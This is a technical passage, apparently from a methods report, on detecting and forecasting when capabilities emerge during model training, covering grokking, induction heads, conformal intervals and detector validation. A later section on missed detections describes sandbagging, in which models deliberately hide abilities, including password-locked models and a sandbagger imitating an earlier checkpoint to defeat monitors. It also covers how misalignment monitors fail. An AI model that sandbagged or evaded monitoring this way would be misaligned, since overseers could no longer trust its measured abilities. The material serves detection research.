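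The equation also predicts an emergence time for models that never form induction heads. With 16 sequences of 16 tokens per update, it predicts that the heads will form after about 37,000 updates. Aoyama and colleagues trained a model with these settings for about 3.9 million updates without getting induction heads, and they excluded it from the fit. A developer therefore has to establish separately that the capability will emerge at all.

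Since $B$ and $C$ are the only inputs, the forecast is the same for every seed of a configuration. Aoyama and colleagues trained six configurations with three seeds each and found little variation between seeds. But the inputs can't explain why Howe's 30 identical models learned to copy at different steps, ranging from 5,650 to 7,400. A forecast of step 6,525 for all of them would be off by at most 875 steps, or about 13% of the forecast. That may be accurate enough for planning a run, and a method that monitors each run is worth the extra effort only if it is more accurate.

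However, someone must already have trained comparable models to know that 6,525 is the right number. The equation can't be used to find that number for a new recipe if other settings have changed. For example, it has no term for the learning rate, which strongly affected timing in Howe's experiments.

### A law for shrinking parameters

Weight decay may offer a simpler way to predict when grokking occurs. It multiplies every parameter by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. If nothing else changed the parameters, the sum of their squares, $V$, would shrink by a fraction of about $2\eta\lambda$ per step. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured a rate of about a quarter of this under AdamW, a standard training algorithm, and calls the correction factor $\kappa$.

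If $V$ starts at $V_{\text{mem}}$ when the network has memorized its training examples, and the network generalizes once $V$ falls to a threshold $V_\star$, the delay between the two events is

$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \dfrac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\ln\dfrac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}$.

This first-passage law predicts when a quantity first reaches a given level. Truong and colleagues estimated $\kappa = 0.252$ and $V_\star = 2{,}501$ from ten runs with the same learning rate, weight decay and modulus. In that setting $\eta$ is 0.001, $\lambda$ is 1 and $V_{\text{mem}}$ is about 11,800, so the predicted delay is about 3,080 steps. The network memorizes its examples by around step 200, so the forecast is available for almost the whole wait.

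They then tested the law on 46 runs in other settings (14 according to the text, although the table of results lists 15).

| Test runs | Number of runs | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, new learning rate or weight decay | 26 | 17.7% |
| The same, plus a network without attention | 34 | 18.0% |
| The same, plus arithmetic with other moduli | 46 | 23.3% |

The delays in these runs differed by a factor of more than 40, so an average error of 23.3% is a good result. Repeated runs in the calibration setting varied by about 20%. The result for the network without attention is a weaker test than it appears, because four of the ten calibration runs used the same kind of network.

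Much of the accuracy comes from the factor $1/(\eta\lambda)$, which a developer can calculate before training. If we scale the 3,080-step delay by this factor alone, without using the measured $V_{\text{mem}}$, the forecasts miss the typical grokking times in the first row's nine settings by about 21% on average. Measuring the parameters reduces this error only slightly.

The errors also varied widely between moduli, averaging 9.5% for a modulus of 89 and 69.5% for a modulus of 53. At 53, the law predicts a delay of about 2,100 steps, while the median run grokked at step 8,100. The threshold was lower at this modulus, about 1,203, but using that value raises the prediction only to about 3,600 steps. The average error is therefore little help in deciding how wide an interval for a new task should be, and Truong and colleagues give no such interval.

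Truong and colleagues' interventions suggest that a fall in $V$ is necessary for grokking but isn't the whole cause. When they held $V$ constant after memorization, or switched off weight decay, none of six networks grokked. In three other runs they cut every parameter by 10% at memorization, which lowers $V$ by 19%. By the law, this should bring grokking forward by about 420 steps, but the median change was a delay of 80 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from 353 steps earlier to 419 steps later. They explain that the parameters must also change direction, which rescaling doesn't achieve. $V$ may therefore be a good predictor of when grokking will happen only while training proceeds normally.

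### A formula based on spectral entropy

The same group proposed a second forecast that can be updated throughout the run. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how evenly a network's final-layer activations spread over the available directions. If $p_k$ is the share of the variance along direction $k$, and there are $d$ directions, the normalized spectral entropy is

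$\tilde H = -\dfrac{\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln d}$.

It is 1 when the variance is equal in all directions and 0 when it lies in only one, so it is closely related to the effective rank described earlier. In ten small transformers that learned modular addition, $\tilde H$ fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 at grokking. The team fitted the number of steps remaining as

$\Delta T = 245{,}000\,(\tilde H - 0.609)^{1.65}$.

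They estimate that a 95% interval for a single run is about 6,000 steps on either side of the forecast.

| Entropy now | Forecast of steps remaining | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 13,300 | 7,300 to 19,300 |
| 0.75 | 9,700 | 3,700 to 15,700 |
| 0.70 | 4,700 | 0 to 10,700 |
| 0.65 | 1,300 | 0 to 7,300 |

These intervals are wide for networks that grokked at step 14,360 on average. The formula explains 54% of the variance in the time remaining ($R^2 = 0.543$). The fit used 1,428 measurements from only ten runs, which provide much less evidence than 1,428 independent measurements would.

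The paper's headline error of 4.1% applies to forecasts made one step before grokking. By then, a rule that always predicts grokking at the next test would be just as accurate. The paper also reports an average advance warning of 12,370 steps, counted from the first forecast with an error below 20%, but a developer can't identify that forecast during the run. A poor series of forecasts can also come close to the right answer by chance and then move away again.

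The threshold of 0.609 is also a problem because it is an average, and individual runs grokked at values from 0.584 to 0.654. At 0.654, where one run grokked, the formula still predicts a wait of about 1,500 steps. If a run falls below 0.609 before grokking, the formula is undefined because it raises a negative number to a fractional power. The threshold also changes with the task, and was 0.655 for combining permutations.

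Low entropy doesn't guarantee grokking either. In a network without attention, $\tilde H$ fell from 0.76 to 0.15 while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. A developer using the formula on this run would have expected grokking at any moment.

### Timing each run from its own precursor

Howe's single-author preprint gives the most complete test so far of forecasts for individual runs. Its main experiments used two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Howe registered the predictions and pass marks before collecting the data, but in the project's own public code repository, with no outside body keeping the record.

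In the main experiment, with the 30 identical models, Howe counted induction as emerged when a model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats (about 7.4 times as much probability on the correct token) at two consecutive tests. The alarm went off when the previous-token score, which measures the first part of the induction circuit, reached 0.10.

For comparison, Howe tried an alarm based on the training loss and chose the best threshold in hindsight. Spearman's $\rho$ measures how well the order of the alarms matches the order of the emergence events, where 1 is a perfect match.

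| Alarm | Spearman's $\rho$ | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls to 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |

The loss alarm and the precursor alarm ranked the runs equally well, but the loss alarm went off after the change had begun, and in at least one run it was 25 steps too late. The precursor alarm's lead time was about 15% of the time to emergence. Slight early improvements in copying did not help with forecasting, since their timing was uncorrelated with the time of emergence ($\rho = -0.03$).

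Howe had registered rank correlation as the only measure for this comparison, and the precursor did not beat the loss on it. Howe reports this and argues that the measure was wrong because it ignored the lead time. I find the argument convincing because the two lead times differ by a factor of about 20, although changing a measure after seeing the results is normally a reason for suspicion.

### Turning past errors into an interval

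Howe used split-conformal prediction to turn an alarm into a range of dates. The method sets the width of the range from errors on earlier runs. It uses some runs to determine the width and others to test it. For a target coverage of 90%, the procedure is as follows.

1. Fix the alarm rule and a point forecast. Howe's forecast was the alarm step plus 975.
2. Apply the forecast to $n$ calibration runs and record the absolute error in each. If the alarm came at step 5,000 and emergence at step 6,050, the forecast was 5,975 and the error is 75 steps.
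3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up.
4. In a new run, add this error to the point forecast and subtract it to get the ends of the interval.

Howe had 15 calibration runs. Since $0.9 \times 16 = 14.4$ rounds up to 15, the procedure takes the largest of the 15 errors, which was 150 steps. The forecast interval for emergence therefore runs from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm.

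The guarantee uses the same ranking argument as a threshold set from negative runs. If the new run is comparable to the calibration runs, its error is the largest of the 16 with probability 1/16, so the interval contains the true date with a probability of at least 15/16, or about 94%. A 90% interval needs at least nine calibration runs, and a 95% interval needs at least 19. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of calibration errors, so the method can't give a finite interval.

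As with those thresholds, the coverage figure is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. About one set in five would give an interval with true coverage below 90%.

A run that raises an alarm but never gains the capability has an effectively infinite error, so a single one among 15 calibration runs would make the 90% interval infinite. Leaving such runs out gives an interval that is valid only if the capability emerges. Howe's interval is of this kind, and the chance of a false alarm must be estimated from separate tests on negative runs.

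A conformal interval doesn't give earlier warning than the signal it is based on. When Howe applied the same method to the loss alarm, the intervals also had good coverage but arrived only about 50 steps before the event.

### Coverage in new runs

The intervals contained the emergence date in all 15 remaining runs. This test may not have been fully independent, because 975 steps is also the median lead over all 30 runs, including the 15 used for testing. Two blind tests avoid this problem, because Howe fixed every number in the rule before training new models in configurations that had not been used to set it.

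| Test | What changed | Dates within the interval | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining runs | Only the seed | 15 of 15 | About 975 steps |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 1,012 steps |
| Second blind test | A new artificial language | 9 of 10 | 988 steps |

The conformal guarantee doesn't cover the blind tests, because the new runs were deliberately not comparable to the calibration runs. The results are encouraging evidence that the rule can still work after certain changes, but the small number of runs limits that evidence. At 95% confidence, 19 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true coverage as low as 78%. The pass mark for the first blind test, seven out of ten, was lenient, because a rule with only 60% coverage would reach it 38% of the time.

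The rule assumes that the lead is constant, and it did so well because neither change affected the lead much. The median lead moved by less than 40 steps from the original 975 in both cases.

### When the learning rate or batch size changes

Howe next looked for changes that would alter the lead, and found that halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A lead of 975 steps would become roughly 2,200 or 2,300 steps, so an interval ending 1,125 steps after the alarm would end more than 1,000 steps too early.

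Counting tokens instead of steps doesn't solve the problem. If the lead were a fixed number of tokens, halving the batch size would double the number of steps, but halving the learning rate would have no effect. Howe therefore concluded that no external clock determines the lead.

A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs with different settings, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to emergence, with a range from 73.9% to 89.8%. (For an artificial language where the previous-token score alone was unreliable, Howe's alarm also required early signs of copying.) The replacement rule predicts emergence between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step.

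Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so the 80 runs can't also be used to test it. Fifty of them came from the original experiment and the two blind tests, where a constant lead fits about as well as a proportional rule, so the evidence for a proportional rule comes mainly from the other 30. In the original experiment's 30 runs, for example, a constant lead of 975 steps would put the alarm at 83% of the time to emergence in the fastest run and 87% in the slowest.

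In a third blind test, with another learning rate, all five emergence dates fell within the new interval, at 1.160 to 1.226 times the alarm step. This result is still compatible with a true coverage of only 55%.

The new rule also gives a much wider interval. Suppose the alarm goes off at step 5,500 in a run with the original configuration.

| Basis of the forecast | Range for emergence | Width in steps |
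|---|---|---|
| Dates in the 30 earlier runs, without an alarm | 5,650 to 7,400 | 1,750 |
| 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 6,325 to 6,625 | 300 |
| 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 6,105 to 7,480 | 1,375 |

For this run, the proportional rule is hardly better than no alarm. Its interval excludes the first 455 steps of the range from earlier runs and extends 80 steps past the end of that range. A developer who has trained many models with exactly this recipe should use the fixed lead. The proportional rule is useful when the learning rate or batch size has changed and there are no earlier emergence dates to use.

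Recalibration could narrow the interval again. In the third blind test, applying the lowest and highest ratios to the alarm at step 5,500 would give an interval from step 6,380 to step 6,743, about 360 steps wide. But five runs are too few for a 90% conformal interval, and a developer training a very large model may have only one run.

It is also unclear whether the ratio applies to ordinary language models. In the five sets of Pythia checkpoints, Howe's precursor alarm came one to eight public checkpoints before the capability emerged. The early checkpoints are spaced by doublings, so when the alarm came at least two checkpoints ahead, the capability emerged at more than twice the alarm step. In those cases, the proportional interval, which ends at 1.36 times the alarm step, would have ended before emergence.

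These public checkpoints can't show how accurately the method predicts when an individual run will gain the capability. Howe points out that the Pythia models in the test had one run per configuration, and all of them gained the capability between the same two checkpoints. PolyPythias has repeated runs but no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so we probably couldn't see small differences in timing there either. A test would need repeated runs on ordinary text, with the precursor recorded every few steps during the first 1,000 steps.

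Howe suggests that the 84.3% may arise because different skills compete for the same parameter updates, but this explanation isn't established, so it is hard to know which changes would alter the ratio. The rule also depends on where the count of steps begins. If a developer resumes training from an older checkpoint with new data, counting from the original start and counting from the restart give different forecasts, and Howe's experiments don't show which to use.

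## Testing a detector before relying on it

The error bounds in the earlier sections depend on assumptions. The bound $T/c$ on false alarms holds only if a model without the capability doesn't beat the baseline on average, and a conformal interval is valid only if the new run is comparable to the calibration runs. A developer can't prove either assumption for a real training run, but can apply the complete detector to runs with known outcomes and count its errors. This also tests things that no theorem covers, such as whether a precursor changes before the capability emerges.

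A handful of runs can refute a false-alarm guarantee but can't confirm it. If a detector's false-alarm probability were 5%, ten negative runs would produce three or more false alarms only about 1% of the time, so three alarms would be strong evidence that something is wrong. Ten runs without a false alarm would be much weaker evidence that the guarantee holds, because a detector with a true rate of 20% would also produce none 11% of the time.

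### A validation procedure

Howe developed a procedure for testing forecasts of emergence, and it suits other detectors too.

1. Define the emergence event by an absolute criterion, including how testers will prompt the model.
2. Divide the known runs into a selection group and a test group. Choose the signal, the threshold and the alarm rule from the selection group alone.
3. Write every constant into a dated record and stop changing them.
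4. Apply the rule once to the test group, or preferably to runs trained after the record was made.
5. Report the false-alarm rate, the share of missed emergence events and the lead times together.

When choosing a rule, Howe allows false alarms in at most 5% of negative runs and requires at least five negative runs in every group. Howe added the minimum after an attempt with only one negative run, where any threshold just above that run's peak would have met the limit. Five is still very few, and with five runs the 5% limit allows no false alarms.

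The groups should consist of whole runs, because neighboring checkpoints of one run are too alike to count as separate evidence. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, the simplest of three predictors wrongly flagged 53 of 251 safe checkpoints, or 21%. If the checkpoints were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 16% to 26%. Resampling whole runs, as the paper did, gave an interval of 8% to 39%.

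Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, show how thoroughly a developer can carry out this procedure when each run needs little compute. They trained 23,788 small image classifiers and used the first few passes through the data to predict which would fail. Before generating any data, they fixed the accuracy below which a completed run counts as a failure. They also permanently set aside 20% of the training configurations and removed 200 duplicate records so that copies of one run could not appear in both groups. To keep the task from being too easy, they sampled many configurations near the border between success and failure. They warn that their error rates therefore apply to this mixture and not to an ordinary set of runs.

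Choosing a rule after seeing the test results makes its error rate look too low. The three predictors in the misalignment study had false-positive rates of 2.0%, 11.6% and 21.1% on the held-out runs. The researchers report all three, but they apparently chose the 2.0% predictor as their main example after seeing these results, so that figure is probably a little too low.

Reporting all the errors together is useful because a monitor can do well on one measure by doing badly on another. In the same study, a monitor based on a single "evil persona" direction missed 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 25.5% of safe ones. Another, based on the total change in the model's activations, flagged 2.0% of safe checkpoints but missed 24.0% of dangerous ones.

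Lead times can also be misleading if they leave out the runs with no alarm. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, tested the commutator defect on modular arithmetic at six learning rates, with three seeds each. Models grokked four of the six operations at every rate, which makes 72 runs if every seed grokked. The lead-time analysis covers only the 43 runs with a detectable alarm, so the alarm may have missed as many as 40% of the grokking events. At high learning rates the defect peaked at only about 20 to 60, while the alarm required at least 20.

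### Kinds of negative run

What an alarm means in a negative run depends on why the capability is missing.

| Reason the capability is missing | How to interpret an alarm |
|---|---|
| Training stopped too early | Possibly correct, since the capability might have emerged later |
| The model learned a different structure that doesn't lead to the capability | False, and a good test of whether the detector is fooled by similar-looking progress |
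| The developer removed the data needed to learn it | False, if no other data can teach it |
| The developer removed a layer needed to perform it | False, if the capability really needs that layer |

Howe calls the first kind of run budget-censored and the second structurally blocked. The last two are manufactured, meaning the developer builds them so that the capability can't form.

It can be hard to tell whether a run is blocked or merely slow. Two of Xu's six operations didn't grok within 200,000 steps, and their test accuracy stayed at or below 78%. But ordinary addition took about 570,000 steps to grok with a lower learning rate and weaker weight decay. Failing to grok within 200,000 steps doesn't prove that an operation can never be learned, although the same two operations also failed at all six learning rates.

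These two operations are still useful negative runs because their commutator defect also grew, by a factor of 30 to 50. In the runs that grokked, it grew at least 513-fold. A 100-fold cutoff would separate the two groups, but Xu points out that the difference is visible only in retrospect, since the curves overlap early in training. A higher cutoff would also give less warning, and a developer would have to test that cutoff on new runs.

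Manufactured runs remove most of the doubt about the outcome, but removing the capability may remove other things too. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science done with generative AI, describes this as a general problem with negative controls. It is often hard to remove the thing under study without changing its surface appearance. If a control lacks both the capability and its surface appearance, a detector that responds only to the appearance will pass the test.

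### The trap language

Howe's main experiment shows how an easy control can make a signal look safer than it is. Howe trained 30 models that learned to copy repeated sequences and 15 that could not. Ten of the 15 learned from the same artificial language with all the repetition removed. The other five had only one layer, and an induction circuit needs two.

The precursor alarm raised no false alarms in the ten runs without repetition. The previous-token score peaked between 0.036 and 0.061 in those runs, well below the alarm level of 0.10. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form anyway and cause false alarms. They didn't form because each word in this language depended only on the word before it. A model could predict the next word from the current one alone, so looking back was useful only for copying. Removing the repetition therefore removed the reason for the precursor to form,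 as well as the capability.

Howe then designed a "trap" language in which the next word also depends on the word before the current one. A previous-token head helps with ordinary prediction in this language, even if nothing repeats. The precursor alarm went off in all ten runs without repetition, between steps 650 and 4,400. The detector had correctly found the previous-token head, but the head was serving another purpose.

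Before collecting these data, Howe had registered a possible remedy, a combined rule that raises an alarm only if the previous-token score and an early improvement in copying both appear at the same evaluation. The rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that did learn to copy, it ranked the emergence dates perfectly and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Using the early improvement in copying alone gave premature alarms in two of those ten runs, so the previous-token score was necessary too.

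The combined rule is clearly better than the precursor alone, but its test was easier, because a model that never sees repetition has little opportunity to improve even slightly at copying. A harder test would use runs in which copying begins to improve and then stalls. Developers also need to know which partial behavior to look for, and Howe acknowledges that for most capabilities of concern, nobody has yet identified a precursor.

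### How much zero false alarms can prove

Howe describes the false-alarm rate as "certified" by 33 manufactured negative runs without a false alarm. If the true probability of a false alarm is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$.

For more than about 20 runs, this is close to $3/n$. The same calculation gives a lower bound on coverage when every interval contains the true date.

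| Result | 95% bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| No false alarms in 10 runs | At most 26% |
| No false alarms in 33 runs | At most 8.7% |
| No false alarms in 59 runs | At most 5% |
| 15 of 15 intervals correct | At least 82% |
| 5 of 5 intervals correct | At least 55% |

The 33 runs are therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate above Howe's limit of 5%. To show that the rate is below 5%, a developer needs 59 negative runs with no false alarms, or 93 with one. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 negative runs with no false alarms. The perfect score in 15 runs also doesn't establish the intended coverage of 90%. "Certified" suggests a firmer limit than these numbers support, although 33 negative runs are more than most studies of precursors have.

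Even the 8.7% bound applies only to a mixture of runs like the one Howe tested. Of the 33 runs, 15 came from the main experiment, three from each of the first two blind tests, two from the third, and ten from the trap language. If the combined rule had a 25% chance of a false alarm in each trap-language run and never raised one in the other 23 runs, it would still pass all 33 tests about 6% of the time. A developer whose run resembles the trap language should use only the ten trap-language runs, which give a bound of 26%.

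Howe's precursor alarm shows how badly pooling can mislead. It had no false alarms in the 21 negative runs before the trap language, which gave an upper bound of 13% on its false-alarm rate. In the trap language, the rate was 100%. The bound was calculated correctly, but all 21 runs came from languages in which the precursor had no other use.

Repeated seeds measure how much results vary within one language, so they also can't show what will happen in a new one. Howe's runs cover only three languages. If these were random draws from all the languages of interest, zero failures in three would be compatible with failure in 63% of them. This is why *Phantom Evidence* recommends reporting which kind of negative case a false-positive rate refers to and whether researchers measured it on similar data or under a real change in conditions.

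### When the training recipe changes

Before the language experiments, Howe tested forecasters on 466 grokking runs. Some runs trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, and others trained simple networks to classify handwritten digits. Howe altered the training in many runs, for example by holding the overall size of the parameters fixed. These changes shifted the time of grokking by a factor of up to about 100.

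In the digit experiments, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new seeds, about 60% of the wait, and raised no false alarms on structurally blocked runs. When Howe then trained it only on unaltered runs and tested it on altered ones, the warning disappeared, as it did for a simpler forecaster based only on parameter size.

The combined forecaster failed because of the measurements that had prevented its false alarms. In the unaltered runs, parameter size helped identify the networks that were ready to generalize. Some interventions held parameter size at values where an ordinary network never generalizes, so the forecaster gave no warning when these networks did. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms on blocked runs that looked like successful ones.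 Tuning a monitor to reduce false alarms on familiar runs may therefore make it miss generalization in unfamiliar ones.

Howe had some success combining the probe with a range of parameter sizes taken from earlier research on the mechanism rather than fitted to the new data. This combination kept a median warning of 12,400 steps and missed no events. However, it depends on knowing the mechanism, and thresholds fitted to either the arithmetic runs or the digit runs didn't work on the other.

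In the arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5%. Some blocked networks, which never generalized, showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before generalizing, so any threshold low enough to flag the successful networks also flagged the blocked ones.

The most impressive early result also failed when Howe tested it on new runs. A spectral probe, which needed no labeled answers, had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning on validation data. On the new runs, it raised false alarms on structurally blocked networks, and a check of individual runs showed that it had mostly detected the intervention. If an intervention makes networks generalize early and also changes the spectrum of their activations, the spectrum will appear to predict generalization. A developer can rule this out by comparing runs that had the same intervention but different outcomes.

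A detector's signal can remain useful after a change in training even when its old threshold no longer works. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, the activations shifted over about 60 steps when the researchers trained a small set of added parameters, but the shift leveled off within 10 steps when they trained the whole model. After this change, the monitor still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones fairly well, but many dangerous ones fell below the old threshold. Similarly, when Naik and colleagues moved predictors between image datasets, the predicted accuracies were far off, but the ranking of runs was much more reliable.

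Recalibration can fix a threshold only if suitable calibration runs are available, including some with the capability. When the misalignment researchers withheld the harmful-advice datasets from calibration, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also withheld a dataset about extreme sports, the only remaining one that had made every model dangerous, it missed 68%. Recalibration also did not make the monitor reliable for models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. A developer should therefore repeat the validation whenever the starting model, training method or timescale changes.

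### Missed detections

Negative runs can't show how often a detector misses a capability. Runs labeled positive can show this only for capabilities that the developer's own tests revealed. If those tests fail to bring out a capability, the run is labeled negative, and a detector that also misses the capability is scored as correct.

One cause is weak prompting. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) notes that prompt-based tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. In the generative models studied in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), adjusting internal representations produced new combinations of concepts after about 6,000 training steps, much earlier than ordinary prompts did.

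Further training can reveal a much larger gap. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, on synthetic grade-school arithmetic problems. A checkpoint from late in pretraining answered only 2.5% of them correctly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, but raised that of a much earlier checkpoint by only 0.4 points. The model had clearly changed in an important way between the two checkpoints, but a detector applied to its accuracy before reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to detect.

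The late checkpoint may not have had the full skill before training with rewards. Random rewards raised its score by only 4.3 points, so the correct rewards probably also added to its skill. Whether this counts as a missed capability depends on how much training the criterion allows.

Another cause is a test that barely covers the capability. Suppose only 10 of 200 four-option questions need a new skill, and the model goes from guessing to answering all ten correctly. Its total score rises from 25% to just under 29%. In the CUSUM detector designed for a jump to 35%, the log evidence for a change would fall by about one point per checkpoint on average, so the detector would probably miss the change for a long time. If the developer scored the ten questions separately, the average number of right answers would jump from 2.5 to 10. If none of the questions require the capability, no detector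 can find it.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which hid their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how any of the five had been trained. After up to 160 hours with transcripts, prompts and internal probes, it classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. When allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

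The sandbagging models were hardest to detect when they imitated a real weaker model. In a training run, an earlier checkpoint is a natural weaker model to imitate. A model that kept reproducing its old answers would give a flat series of scores, and changing the threshold wouldn't help.

Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored full performance in all the sandbagging models, but training on other tasks didn't. A developer could therefore give every checkpoint the same brief training and monitor the scores afterwards. Since the training sometimes improved harmless models too, the baseline should come from earlier checkpoints that received the same training. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to unlock than ones that sandbag for their own reasons. They give no error rates, because they had only ten models and one team of evaluators.

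Repeating even brief training at 100 checkpoints takes compute. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* reports that editing a few internal activations, without changing the parameters, recovered as much hidden performance in password-locked models as fine-tuning did. The same signal could detect sandbagging on new datasets, but not when a different mechanism hid the capability. A developer can include deliberately locked models in the test group to measure how often the whole process, from prompt to alarm, misses a capability.

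### One large run

Developers training frontier models, the most capable models of their time, most need a reliable detector, but they may have only one run of a given size and recipe. They can't train 59 copies with the capability blocked, so they have to use substitutes.

Smaller blocked runs are the easiest to obtain. Howe trained 118 small language models on a single consumer graphics card, and thinks a library of blocked runs is the most useful thing frontier developers could adopt. Smaller runs can rule out bad signals, as the trap language did, but they are much less useful for setting a threshold, because thresholds often fail when the model changes. For example, the misalignment monitor failed on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, although *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* reports that it transferred well to Phi-4, another model of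 that size.

A realistic capability may also be difficult to block. A developer could remove papers on virology from the training data, but the model might still learn some of the subject from textbooks or news articles, so the developer has to confirm with a strong test that the capability is absent. Removing a layer works only when the capability depends on that layer, and few capabilities are understood well enough to identify one.

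Developers can use public checkpoints to test a detector without training the models themselves. The PolyPythias suite provides 50 training runs. Van der Wal and colleagues report that none of its model sizes did better than guessing on four of the harder tests, including ARC Challenge, while all of them learned something on easier tests such as SciQ. A developer could therefore measure false alarms on the hard tests and misses on the easy ones. If the detector raised no false alarms on ARC Challenge in 50 runs, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be 5.8%, but only for that test and for models of up to 410 million parameters. The suite can also be used to measure false alarms on simple skills, since Baherwani and colleagues found that some seeds of the smaller models never learned to repeat a string.

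Larger public models usually have only one run per configuration. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses nine models from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia families, with up to 13 billion parameters. Such models are useful for checking whether a precursor comes first in different kinds of model. In the OLMo-2 checkpoints, Howe found the previous-token head after 1 billion tokens of training and the ability to copy only at the next checkpoint examined, after 21 billion. This confirms the order, but the checkpoints are too far apart to give more than a rough lead time.

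Checkpoint spacing varies greatly between suites. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), OLMo-3-7B has a checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens, but Apertus-8B has one about every 210 billion. Copying probably emerged well before the first public Apertus checkpoint. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 checkpoints from the early training of OLMo-2 1B, spaced about 2 billion tokens apart. This denser set could narrow the interval in which copying emerges.

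Large runs also fluctuate in ways that small experiments may not reproduce. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) finds that a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model consistently generalizes better after 4.5 trillion training tokens than after 4.9 trillion. Apertus models with 8 and 70 billion parameters also switched back and forth between repeating familiar patterns and learning from the examples in a prompt. Replaying such a run through a detector would show whether it wrongly flags such a switch as a new capability.

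A developer's own past runs are usually the closest match to the new run in data, software and size. If no earlier model had the capability, all of them are negative runs. A replay of a past run must give the detector only the information available at each checkpoint, so the detector can't use the run's final maximum or any threshold chosen with knowledge of the outcome.

Past runs without the capability can't show how often the detector would miss it. To estimate this, the developer can add an artificial rise to the recorded results, for example by changing some wrong answers to right ones from checkpoint 60 onward. This measures how quickly the detector finds a rise of that size in realistic noise, but not whether the real capability would produce such a rise.

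Pooling these substitutes doesn't make them more comparable to the new run. Suppose a detector gives no false alarms in 10 small blocked runs, 50 public runs and 8 of the developer's past large runs. Pooling all 68 gives an upper bound of 4.3% on the false-alarm rate, but the 8 large runs, which are the most comparable, give 31% on their own. Even that bound may not apply if the new model is much larger than the models in those 8 runs.

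For a single large run, it is therefore safer to base the threshold on the general bound $T/c$, with fresh questions and a wide null hypothesis, and to use the other runs to look for failures. The response to an alarm should also allow for the remaining uncertainty. Naik and colleagues had thousands of held-out runs, yet they recommend using their predictions to inform decisions, not to stop a run automatically.

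## Reporting a detection, a forecast or a null result

Most readers of a developer's report will not know how the detector works. They may be executives deciding whether to continue a training run, or outsiders judging whether the developer was careful. The developer therefore has to state which error rate it has limited, and under what assumptions.

### Wording for four kinds of result

The invented run from the earlier sections provides the first two examples. With tests every 5,000 steps and a threshold of 2,000, a Shiryaev–Roberts detector would have raised its alarm at checkpoint 8. The developer could write:

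> The detector raised an alarm at step 40,000. If the model's accuracy had stayed at chance level, the probability of any alarm in the 100 planned tests would have been at most 5%.

The reported error bound is an upper limit on the chance of an alarm if nothing has changed. The detector alone can't support the different claim that "we are 95% confident that the model has the capability." The report should include the number of planned tests because the bound depends on it. If the developer extends the run to 200 tests and keeps the same threshold, the bound rises to 10%.

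A confidence set supports a sentence about the date:

> If the alarm was correct, the score first rose between steps 30,000 and 40,000 (95% confidence).

The "if" has to stay, because the method guarantees coverage only for correct alarms. In the example, accuracy rises only to 35%, so a developer whose criterion for emergence is 50% has dated a change but not an emergence event.

For a forecast, Howe's fixed-lead rule is a suitable example. After a precursor alarm at step 5,500, the developer could write:

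> If this model learns to copy, we expect it to do so between steps 6,325 and 6,625. In two blind tests, intervals from this rule contained the true date in 19 of 20 runs.

The counts are more informative than "90% interval" because they show how much testing supports the forecast. The developer should also report the false alarms in the trap language, since the interval is meaningless for a run that cannot learn to copy.

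When there is no alarm, the report should state the smallest change that the detector would probably have caught:

> The detector raised no alarm in 100 tests. It had about a 90% chance of catching a lasting rise from 25% to 32% if at least ten tests took place at the new level.

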